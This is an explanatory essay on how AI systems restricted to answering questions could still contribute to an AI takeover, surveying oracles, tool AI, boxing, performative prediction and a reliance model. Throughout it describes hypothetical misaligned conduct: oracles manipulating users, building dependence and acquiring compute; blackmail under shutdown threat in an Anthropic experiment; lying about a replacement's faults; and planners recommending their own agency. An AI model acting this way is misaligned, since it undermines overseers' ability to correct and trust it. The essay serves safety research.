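# How AI systems built only to answer questions could lead to an AI takeover

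## Answer-only AI and what a takeover by it would mean

Some AI systems only produce answers, forecasts or advice, and people decide whether to act on them. Researchers who worry about very capable AI have long considered building only systems of this kind, because a machine that can only answer questions looks much easier to control than one that runs factories or moves money. The hope is reasonable, but it assumes that answering is very different from acting. A doctor who can only talk to patients by phone can still get them to take pills. If people routinely follow an AI's answers, it may matter little that they, rather than the AI, carry out the actions.

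### Oracles, tools, predictors and agents

An *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only through the answers it gives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling one. An oracle is like a telephone advice line, where callers get only words, whatever the adviser knows or wants.

*Tool AI* computes results and shows them to a person, but does not act on them itself. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car.

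A *predictor* is a system trained to output probabilities or likely continuations, like a phone keyboard that suggests the next word of a message. An *agent* is a system that chooses its outputs for their effect on the world, in pursuit of some goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Manus, a popular AI agent that can search the web and make purchases online for its user.

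The labels overlap, because "oracle" describes the channel a system has, "predictor" describes its training, and "agent" describes how it picks its outputs. One system can be both an oracle and an agent, like an adviser on a phone line who only answers questions but earns a commission on what callers buy. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page reports an older taxonomy, by Luke Muehlhauser, that separates oracles with goals from those that merely calculate outputs. It divides the calculators into advisors, which work out what people ought to do, and question-answerers, which only reply to what someone asked. These two are hard to tell apart in practice, because "Which of these drugs lowers blood pressure most?" and "Which of these drugs should I take?" will often get the same reply.

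A current chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, which produces a base model, a kind of predictor. They then train it further with rewards and penalties. Some rewards reflect human preferences between answers, and others come from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. Finally, they build the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that puts several models behind a chat window and adds web access and links to other applications. Developers can also add a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions, often with a memory that carries results from one step to the next. The same model may serve as something close to an oracle when a user asks about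 a rash and as an agent when the user asks it to book a doctor's appointment.

It is harder to settle how much the extra training changes the model itself. LawZero, a nonprofit, is trying to build a predictor without goals. Its overview *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, holds that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that developers can easily make it so through scaffolding, training it to follow instructions, or reinforcement learning (the training by reward and penalty just described). On that view, a chatbot is a predictor with an unknown amount of added goal-directedness.

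### What would count as a takeover

*Takeover* means AI systems gaining power that people can no longer take back. It need not be violent or sudden. A finance ministry that follows an AI's budget forecasts has given the system some influence, but the ministry can still stop using it. If twenty years later nobody on the staff can draw up a budget without the system, and every pension formula refers to its output, the ministry may no longer be able to stop.

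For a takeover to count as an AI takeover, the power also has to end up with AI systems. If a general stages a coup using an oracle's plan, the general holds the power. That is a different kind of disaster, unless the new regime then finds that it cannot govern without the oracle.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, *loss of control*, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, bad AI advice that millions of people followed could wreck a banking system and leave nobody in charge, including the AI. It seems easier for an answer-only system to cause this kind of disruption than to take over.

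An answer-only system could also contribute to a takeover by another AI. Suppose a company asks an answer-only system whether a new and much more capable agent is safe to release, and the system wrongly answers yes. Relying on that answer, the company releases the agent, which then takes over.

### Three routes to influence

Most published takeover stories feature AI systems with far-reaching goals and long-term plans of their own. An oracle could fit that pattern if it had goals and pursued them through its answers. If asked to assess its own replacement, it might report faults that don't exist. It could do this even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving, because survival helps with almost any other goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), also from LawZero, cites theoretical work to that effect.

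LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* suggests where a model's first goals might come from. Human writing is full of people pursuing aims, so a model that learns to imitate it can pick up some of those aims. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model to behave more like a single coherent agent. LawZero calls the result *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which models could do more than answer questions. In one, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictitious firm's email account and then threatened to shut them down, and the models resorted to blackmail. LawZero grants that parts of the set-up were contrived, and that the Claude model stopped blackmailing once its instructions put ethical principles first. The experiment is decent evidence that unwanted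 goals can appear, but weaker evidence of how a model would pursue them if it could only answer questions.

However, a system can influence people without having goals. Training, or another form of selection, may favour answers that steer people even though nothing in the model aims to steer them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that helps to distinguish such a model from one that does aim to steer people. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

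Their smallest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Because of ice, the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%. A mouse that has learned of the change goes left, so it passes the test. A rock blocking a pipe fails the test because it would stay in the same place if the pipe were wider.

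Thermostats are harder to classify. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that made it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, because the policy does not adapt after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

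For example, if a chatbot's makers train it on human ratings and the raters prefer answers that flatter them, training will produce more flattery, even if no part of the model represents flattery as an aim. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that this kind of training rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them, which creates pressure towards outputs that steer people. The same pressure can operate after training if a company tries two versions of a product and keeps the one that users come back to.

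In the remaining route, people supply both the goals and the actions, so the model needs no goals of its own and its training needs no bias. A chess program that displays a rating for each legal move is a tool. If someone connects it to a robot arm that plays the top-rated move, the combination is an agent, even though the rating program is unchanged. LawZero calls this *explicit agency*, giving the example of a language model inside a loop that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect economic pressure to push in this direction, since every human check takes time and money.

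A remedy for one route to takeover can leave the others open. Even if a predictor certainly had no goals, someone could still deliberately misuse it or build a larger agentic system around it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concedes that the safety argument for its own design concerns hidden goals in the predictor and does not by itself cover these other risks.

### How much agency an oracle has

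*Agency* is the degree to which a system has goals, plans over time and has ways to act. Fornasiere and colleagues break it into three components: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier whose training rewards only accurate probabilities does not. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and removing any one should reduce the danger substantially. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and concludes that the safest AI is strictly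 non-agentic.

Restricting a system to answering questions limits its affordances but does not eliminate them, and it leaves the system's goals and intelligence unchanged. Fornasiere and colleagues write, correctly, that a brilliant, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world, but an oracle has at least the affordance of giving people answers to read. How much an answer can affect the world depends on who reads it. A forecast that a hobbyist would read out of curiosity could inform policy at a central bank. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in their daily lives.

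Genewein and colleagues argue that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose action space is text, though it has less control over events and acts through a narrower channel than other agents. In a persistent world, today's answer affects which questions arrive tomorrow. They argue that even an oracle whose only goal was to minimise its future prediction errors would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

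An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive arises. An oracle has two possible replies to today's question. The straightforward reply has a 90% chance of being right and will lead the user to ask a hard question tomorrow, which the oracle has a 60% chance of getting right. The other reply has only a 70% chance of being right but will lead the user to ask an easy question, which the oracle has a 95% chance of getting right. An oracle that counts only today's answer gives the straightforward reply. One that counts both days expects 1.5 correct answers from the straightforward reply and 1.65 from the other, so it misleads the user even though its only goal is accuracy.

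Part of the disagreement with LawZero is about the meaning of "agent". In the broad sense common in reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that receives observations and emits actions, which includes an oracle. In the narrower sense, an agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so an oracle that would give the same answers whatever their effects is not an agent. Bengio and colleagues hold that a predictor can forecast the consequences of its own answers without choosing the answers by those consequences. This is compatible with the DeepMind argument, which starts from an oracle whose objective already covers future errors. The real dispute is about what a system optimises for after training, and how anyone would find out when either kind of oracle might answer today's question identically.

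Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, once made a broader argument, summarised on LessWrong, that any intelligent system must pick the few correct beliefs from the many possible ones. This makes it an optimiser with correct beliefs as its goal. More computing power would help it reach that goal, so even an oracle might want to turn everything around it into computers. The last step looks weak, because a pocket calculator also picks the correct sum from endlessly many wrong ones, and its choice doesn't depend on what the sum will do to the world.

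### Four recurring mechanisms

Whichever route is at work, the system tends to exert influence through a few mechanisms. The most familiar is the manipulative answer, which the system gives because of its effect on the reader, or which training has favoured because of that effect. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists, among the problems with oracles, that their responses may manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions. Flattery is a milder form of manipulation that most chatbot users have probably met.

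A prediction can also help make itself true. If a trusted system forecasts a petrol shortage in a city, drivers fill their tanks and cause the shortage. Researchers call a forecast a *performative prediction* if announcing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose a forecast that will make itself true.

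Other answers contain plans. Suppose a hospital manager asks how to cut costs and receives a plan with forty steps, the thirty-first of which gives a piece of software sole authority over purchasing. The system could include that step without aiming to give software more power, simply because it searched for whatever cut costs most. The manager could judge each step individually but would have no good way to judge where all forty would lead.

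Users also turn outputs into actions. They may do this by hand, without checking the outputs carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes this tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, called *automation bias*. Users may also write a few lines of code that pass each output straight to a bank account or a control system, so no person reads the answer before it takes effect.

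## The boxed oracle: an AI with goals whose only action is to answer

The oldest worry about answer-only AI concerns a system that has goals and can pursue them only by talking. Its makers do not trust it, so they keep it in a sealed room with no network connection and only one text channel to its operators, which researchers call *boxing*.

Suppose an agriculture ministry owns such an oracle, and the oracle has a goal that more control over events would help it achieve. The first question is about a wheat disease, and the oracle answers correctly because the ministry would switch it off if it gave bad advice. Scientists spend months confirming the answer in field trials. The next fifty answers are also right, and since the trials cost money and never find a mistake, the ministry runs fewer of them. Within a few years, farmers plant whatever the oracle recommends. Then an official asks how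 to distribute seed. Two schemes would feed the country equally well, but one needs new instructions every morning that only the oracle can work out. The oracle recommends that one, without saying anything false. After a decade of similar choices, the ministry can't switch the oracle off without risking a famine.

The sealed room worked as intended throughout. It kept the oracle from affecting the world except through its operators, but the oracle needed no other route. The story depends on an oracle that cares about more than the present answer and can roughly foresee where its answers lead, and on operators who have stopped checking them.

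Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) and the paper *Thinking inside the box* (*Minds and Machines*, 2012) set out most of the argument. Yudkowsky was the more sceptical about oracles. In a comment under his essay, he said that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would provide, because Bostrom thought the idea might be important.

### Why an accurate oracle might want more computers

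Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent oracle would need at least the goal of answering questions, because it would have to decide what to find out, which problem-solving strategies to use and how to improve its own code. He was replying to people who thought that an AI built to answer questions would not need goals at all. A friend who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, but even this trivial answer depends on a lot of purposeful activity. Somebody designed the friend's watch, the friend bought it, and the friend had to turn their head to look at it, a skill learned in infancy.

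Once a system has that goal and looks beyond the present question, resources such as computing power and data become useful to it. Suppose an oracle answers 100 questions a day and gets 80 right, but would get 85 right with twice the computing power. Over a year, the extra hardware would give it about 1,800 more correct answers. If it counts correct answers over that year, it could give quite a few bad answers to get the hardware and still increase its total. It might not have to give any, since it could be true that it would make fewer mistakes with more processors, and it could simply say so.

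Easier questions would also help the oracle answer accurately, as the two-day example in the previous section showed. Yudkowsky's extreme version is a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive quick answers that take few resources. Such an oracle would have an excellent record, since the goal of answering accurately doesn't specify who should ask the questions or what they should be about.

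LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a classic version of the story, which may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same claim about an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi.

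In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude did not turn the solar system into computing hardware to do so. A very hard question therefore does not by itself produce the drive to acquire more hardware. This is only mildly reassuring, because the original argument was about a system that has the proof as its goal and some way of getting more hardware. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who took the result as a warning sign because he thought the same methods should also make AI better at making AI.

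How strong the drive would be depends on details that these stories leave out. The AI calculating pi can always use another computer, because pi has no last digit. An oracle that has to say yes or no by noon, and cares only about that one answer, has no use for a data centre that opens next year. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) puts the general claim in decision-theoretic terms and concludes that it contains some truth but may not predict much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A newly boxed oracle is far from having such a chance, so the argument is probably weakest in the ministry's first year with the oracle and strongest in the tenth.

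### The trouble with asking for accuracy

Giving the oracle a modest goal, such as accuracy alone, might not avoid these problems. *Thinking inside the box* points out that accuracy is itself hard to specify, because a literally true answer may not be informative. If asked what will happen if a new heart drug goes on sale, an oracle could reply that some patients will get better and others will not, which is true but useless. Rewarding it for every true detail would be no better, since the reply could run to a million pages.

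The designers want the oracle to give the few facts that matter to the person asking. To pick those out, the oracle needs a good idea of what matters to people, and getting that into a machine is much of the problem the designers had hoped to avoid by building an oracle. They could let the operators judge which answers are informative, but then the oracle's goal would be to give answers that operators rate highly, which is different from giving informative ones. When several answers are equally accurate, the accuracy goal doesn't determine which one the oracle gives, so the choice can depend on any other preference it has, as happened with the seed.

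Another suggestion is to give the oracle the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky considers a crude version, in which any other effect counts as infinitely bad. Every computer has other effects. A spinning hard drive, for example, slightly shifts nearby objects through its gravity, and such small disturbances can grow into large ones. Every option is therefore infinitely bad, and the goal gives the oracle no way to choose between them. Yudkowsky admits that this proposal is silly, but says people had made it to him. A sensible version would ignore trivial effects, but somebody would have to define "trivial", along with what counts as a question, who counts as a programmer and what the programmers meant.

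Yudkowsky claims that building an oracle that behaves as people imagine is a large technical problem about values, similar to building a safe AI that acts freely. He does not conclude that building an oracle is impossible.

His essay also raises a problem that can arise without a hostile goal. A farmer asks for a chemical that kills a particular beetle, and the oracle names one. The oracle can foresee that the chemical will also wipe out the local bees, but the farmer didn't ask about bees. A human adviser who knew this would speak up, because advisers usually care about some of the same things as their clients, but an oracle whose only goal is to answer the question has no reason to mention the bees.

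### The people outside the room

*Thinking inside the box* treats the people around the oracle as the weak point, because they make mistakes, compete with one another and hurry. The ministry made an ordinary mistake. Each decision to skip a field trial was reasonable given the oracle's record so far, but an oracle that meant to exploit the ministry's trust later would have produced the same record.

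Competition makes it harder to check an oracle's answers carefully. If two countries each have an oracle, the one that tests every answer for six months falls behind the one that does not. A reader made a similar point in the discussion under *Dreams of Friendliness*, arguing that advice that has to pass through humans is slow, so a rival who builds robots instead may win. Another reader replied that people who could cooperate on AI safety at all could also agree to build only oracles. That seems right, but the safety of the box would then depend on a treaty.

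A rival can also cancel the benefit of an oracle that wants to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that wants to help a defender against an attacker but cannot tell which of them is asking. In one of its games, a treasure is in one of two places, and each player picks one to search. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and otherwise each gets one half. Without advice, each player averages one half. If the oracle could tell only the defender where the treasure is, her average would rise to three quarters. But both players hear the answer, so both go to the right place and her average is still one half.

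Yudkowsky informally tested whether a boxed AI could talk a person into letting it out by playing the AI himself. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he won two games for stakes of $10 and $20, then won one and lost two for much larger sums. The players had agreed to keep the conversations secret, so the evidence is five games without transcripts, all with Yudkowsky as the AI. At least some people who were certain they would refuse were persuaded, but the games don't show how often that would happen. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion in proper trials.

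### Reliance as a resource

For years, the claim that operators would gradually come to depend on a boxed oracle was argued only informally. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) turned it into a mathematical model. The paper starts with a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking, and a year later can no longer find the way alone.

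The model's central quantity is ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the oracle's advice. At ε = 0 the oracle has no influence, and at ε = 1 it acts through the person as if it were an agent. Each message can raise ε, and ε fades if the oracle stops encouraging dependence. If η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades, the next value of ε is (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε). The oracle's reward is the person's approval, which rises with ε on the assumption that people who defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. The oracle can therefore give up some approval now to build reliance and gain more approval later. Oberman calls this the oracle's analogue of acquiring resources.

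In the worked example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so the oracle loses 0.1 points of approval by sending it. Starting from no reliance, the message raises ε by 0.01, which earns an extra 0.01 points in every later round. Reliance does not fade, and the oracle values each round at 95% of the one before. The later gains from a first such message total about 0.097 in a session of fifteen rounds, which is less than the loss, and about 0.102 in a session of sixteen, which is more. The best policy is therefore to answer without building dependence in fifteen-round sessions and to start building it in sixteen-round ones, even though the reward function is the same in both.

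Under the formula, if the sessions never end, the oracle builds reliance until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time, and then stops. An oracle that values each round at 99% of the one before continues until about 90%. One that values each round at less than about 91% of the one before never starts. So this behavior requires quite little agency. The oracle has to look some way ahead, but its only goal is approval, and it does not seek power for its own sake.

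Oberman then asks which safeguards would help. Operators learn nothing from checking before launch that no single answer can move the person by more than ε, because that is true by definition, and ε keeps rising. A fixed cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from any given point, though the proven limit is loose. With the 95% figure, it rules something out only if the cap is below 5%. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the oracle's reason to build dependence. Neither measure undoes past steering or stops people's own skills from fading. Resetting may also be harder than it looks, because wiping the machine's memory does not remove the user's habit of deferring. The model allows for this by letting a trusting user start each session already somewhat reliant on the oracle.

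The numbers are illustrative, and Oberman describes the equation for reliance as "deliberately a caricature". The results depend most on the assumption that dependent users give higher ratings, which is plausible but built into the model. The model also leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

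### If the oracle has no goals

All of this assumes that the system has goals, and Yudkowsky's reason for expecting goals is weaker than the rest of his case. A system can pick out correct answers without having preferences about the outside world, as the pocket calculator in the previous section does. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection, writing that one can quibble about terminology but that the optimisation pressure has to be there. He leaves open what the pressure is directed at, and whether training could give a goal to a system that nobody designed to have one.

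Much of the original story depends on the oracle having goals. Without them, it would have no use for more computers and no reason to prefer the seed scheme that needs it every morning. It would still fail to mention the bees. The ministry would probably still stop running field trials, since it stopped them because the answers were good, and its experts would still forget how to manage without the oracle. Oberman notes that this loss of skill needs no incentive on the oracle's part. The ministry could end up just as unable to switch the machine off, but no AI would be using the power that the ministry had lost, so the result would be closer to fragility than to takeover. That might change if developers used approval ratings to choose which versions of the oracle to keep, and so ended up favouring versions that encourage dependence.

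*Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. That still seems about right. Restricting the AI to a text channel rules out many actions, and later designs are meant to rule out more by shrinking the channel or scoring the oracle only on answers that nobody reads. Mattsson and colleagues cite the 2012 paper for its warning that isolation offers little guarantee of safety if the AI's aims differ from its users'.

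Bengio and colleagues respond by proposing to train the system inside the box from the start, in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Earlier researchers mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that was already built. Mattsson and colleagues point out that even if this training succeeded, if one group can build an oracle, others presumably can too, and they may not keep theirs in a box.

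## The route planner: tool AI and answers that contain plans

The boxed oracle was dangerous mainly because it had goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed building AI without goals. He criticised the Singularity Institute, the small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that any advanced AI would pursue goals and that people would therefore have to confine it or give it the right ones.

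His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and look at another. The scores don't depend on whether the driver accepts the suggestion, so the program has no incentive to mislead.

Karnofsky described the general design as two steps. The program first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data. It then explains the result to the user, including what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well. An agent takes the same first step but then carries out the action. Karnofsky had earlier written the design as a few lines of code in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. A loop goes through every possible action, predicts its outcome, scores the outcome against what the user asked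 for and keeps the action with the best score. The last line reports that action.

Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI, because almost all existing software either works this way or easily could. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking one. If so, programmers could keep the scoring and leave out the step that takes the action. Someone replying to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) credited him with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but added that people were turning it into agents as fast as they could.

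### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied at length the same year, partly in defense of his institute. As with oracles, he argued that a safe planner would take nearly the same skills to build as a safe agent, and that specialists should work on such problems full-time whichever design was chosen. He also denied that planners were the obvious choice. Well-known AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not settled on them, and most software acts without asking the user for approval, as a car does when it adjusts the fuel mix.

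Yudkowsky's other argument was about how the planner would find its plans. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a planner for harder problems could examine only a tiny share of the possible plans. It would have to invent promising ones, so its answer would depend partly on which plans were easy for it to invent. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took about thirty years of mathematics and programming to establish that twenty moves are sometimes necessary and always enough to solve it. A planner that did better than humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write new programs rather than just look up a route.

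A solution to the cube is at least easy to check, since anyone can make the twenty moves and look at the result. Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, to people who cannot tell whether the protein will fold as predicted. They could still test it on cells in a dish. A government given a thirty-year plan for pension reform has no comparable small-scale test, and can only test the plan fully by carrying it out.

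A plan that nobody can check can do harm even if the planner has no goals of its own. Suppose a town asks for the cheapest way to treat its sewage. One in every thousand possible plans pollutes the river, and these plans are cheaper than all the others because keeping a river clean costs money. A planner that examines 100 random plans and recommends the cheapest will recommend a polluting plan about 10% of the time, and one that examines 10,000 will do so almost every time. Because the town asked only about cost, a planner that searches more plans is more likely to recommend one that pollutes the river.

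The hospital manager with the forty-step plan made the same mistake as the town. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* wrote that driving directions are probably fine, but that someone who follows a big, complicated plan without understanding it could take over the world unknowingly. AI systems would gain that power only if the plan put them in charge, which it might well do if they were good at the job.

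In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he did not completely deny that tools could be safer than agents. He objected that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but leaves most of the difficult mathematics undone.

### A report that ends the disease

Some plans could do harm as soon as somebody reads them. The following example uses invented numbers and is based on a case that a LessWrong reader suggested and Yudkowsky repeated in simpler form. A doctor asks a tool how to end a patient's disease most reliably. The tool measures success as the probability that the patient will not have the disease in a year. It predicts that if it reports that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does, there is a 95% chance that the patient will despair and commit suicide. The tool counts this as a success because a dead patient has no disease.

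Whether the tool would consider such a report depends on what it is scoring. A comment under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of his argument, raises this question. The prediction step could predict what would happen if people carried out an action or if the program displayed it, and these give different rankings.

| Option | Score if the tool rates treatments | Score if the tool rates reports |
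|---|---|---|
| Lethal injection | 100% | About 0%, because no doctor would give it |
| Surgery | 90% | 85%, because some patients would refuse |
| Drug | 80% | 78%, because some patients would forget doses |
| "Nothing can be done" | Not a treatment, so not rated | 95% |

A tool that rates treatments puts the lethal injection first, but the doctor can see that this is a terrible recommendation and move down the list to surgery. A tool that rates reports gives a low rating to a recommendation that the doctor will reject, so it passes over the injection and chooses the report that achieves its effect through the patient's reaction.

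Both versions count death as a cure and search competently for whatever meets that faulty criterion. Only the second chooses its presentation for the effect it will have, and so avoids the one check that would have caught the fault. Taking away the tool's ability to act would not help, because the patient is the one who acts. Requiring the patient to be alive would rule out this report, but the tool could still choose others for their effects. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the tool scored how happy patients ended up, it would have a reason to convince them to take drugs.

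Stuart Armstrong, lead author of *Thinking inside the box*, gave a cruder example in *Tools versus agents*. Suppose a plan is to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the human race. People would abandon it after the first couple of murders, so it would fail, and a planner that took this into account would never propose it. Such a planner would propose only plans that people could not stop or would not want to stop until it was too late.

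### Who writes the summary

Karnofsky's design is meant to be safer. The tool ranks the actions and then explains the ranking, and it isn't instructed to choose the explanation that gets the best result. This separation works in the disease example.

The tool still has to explain its plans, though, and Armstrong thought that this was nearly the whole problem. An efficient plan for killing everyone would consist of steps like implementing this algorithm, funding that laboratory and sending this email to that politician, with no mention of killing. The user would depend on the tool's summary to learn what those steps would lead to. A useful summary has to pick out the consequences that the user cares about, which is as hard here as it was for the oracle that aimed only at accuracy.

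Users could not solve this by asking for several summaries and picking the best, because they would not know what the summaries described. Armstrong suggested that developers could train the summariser on toy problems and spot-check the results, but he did not think this would give much security for plans that affect the future of humanity.

Karnofsky replied to this kind of worry with the example of Google Maps. Its map makes a suggested route easy to judge, even though the software does not think like a driver and a printout of its calculations would mean nothing to one. Yudkowsky answered with the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out. Yudkowsky did want to keep parts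 of his own AI understandable to its programmers, but he expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

So Karnofsky's defence requires that users can check two things: that the program ranks plans without regard to how people will react to its report, and that the summary mentions every consequence they would object to. Both are easy to check with a route map. The first is also fairly easy to check if programmers write the ranking and the explanation as separate code, as Karnofsky expected. He conceded that some ways of building AI might not allow this separation, such as copying a human brain without understanding it. Today's language models have a similar problem, because the same network can produce both the plan and the explanation.

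### The planner as part of the plan

Even a tool that summarizes its plans honestly may recommend that people stop using it as a tool. Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. A good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, which include a very capable AI as well as money, staff and contacts.

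Imagine a delivery company that asks a planner how to reduce late parcels, which are now 10% of the total. If managers read the planner's advice every Monday and adjust the routes themselves, late parcels will fall to 7%. If the planner sends new instructions straight to the drivers every minute, they will fall to 3%. The planner ranks the second arrangement first. It would have given the same ranking if the company had been choosing between two other people's programs, so the ranking doesn't show any desire for power. *Tools versus agents* says, "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences".

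The plan need not mention agents. It could be a long list of changes that has this effect, or it could lead people to consult the planner so often that the planner is effectively in charge. A planner with no goals might even recommend the ministry's seed scheme, simply because daily adjustments produce slightly more wheat.

A reader objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop should stop, just as Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu to someone who asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan could still be to turn it into an agent. This seems right, but Google Maps is safe for another reason, which is that it can only suggest roads. A planner restricted to roads, drug doses or chess moves cannot recommend that people turn it into an agent. Karnofsky's code, however, goes through "all possible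 actions", including giving the planner a company to run.

When a critic complained that the scenario was too vague, Armstrong said that he could easily construct a toy case in which a tool's top plan is to become an agent. He said the real question was how far this would carry over to real systems, and that answering it would be a much longer project. In the delivery company, at least, the managers can see what the planner recommends and can decide that 7% is good enough.

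### When the answer is another AI

The managers would have a harder time if they asked for a design for a better planner. Tallinn suggested in Karnofsky and Tallinn that developers would want to ask for this, because improving the program would be the easiest way to get more out of it. He also pointed out that the tool would not have to rewrite itself, since writing a different AI might be enough.

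Karnofsky was doubtful in 2011. He argued that evolution had shaped human prediction by trial and error over millions of years, and that a machine that copied human prediction might need a great deal of trial and error to find improvements. He thought the owner of such a machine would first ask it for medical advances or superweapons. He accepted that it would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, but he worried more about the user than about the machine.

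Tallinn tried to sum up what Karnofsky would have to believe to consider the institute's work nearly worthless. He would have to believe that the first AI with human-level abilities would be a planner of this kind, that its predictions would have no side effects, and that nobody could use it to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough.

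The two-step design gives little protection here, because it keeps the first program from acting but doesn't restrict the program it designs. Suppose a company asks its tool for the system that will score highest on a test of running warehouses. If agents run warehouses better than tools do, the search will find an agent, just as it found the polluting sewage plant. The company might receive half a million lines of code that pass every test it can think of. Those tests could be less informative than testing a new protein in a dish, because a capable agent, unlike a protein, might behave differently when someone is watching.

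Karnofsky partly answered this by proposing that a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, then stop and hand over a new tool. Someone would then have to check that the new program really was a tool. If each version were harder to understand than the last, the final one would be the hardest to check, and the people checking it would probably want help from the previous version.

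### Byrnes's case for building oracles anyway

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, relied on that kind of help in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). He was answering people who thought oracles were not worth the trouble because someone would build agents anyway. He assumed that researchers would build very capable oracles that always gave honest, non-manipulative answers.

Byrnes argued that people who had such an oracle and needed something more powerful could ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent, then make the changes themselves. A less restrained design will always be tempting, so people would have to agree at some point not to build the most dangerous systems, and they might as well do so while they have only oracles. It should also be harder for a rogue employee to turn an oracle into an unrestrained agent than to remove the safeguards from an existing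 agent. Byrnes was unsure how much harder. If the oracle already produces good plans, turning it into an agent takes little extra work.

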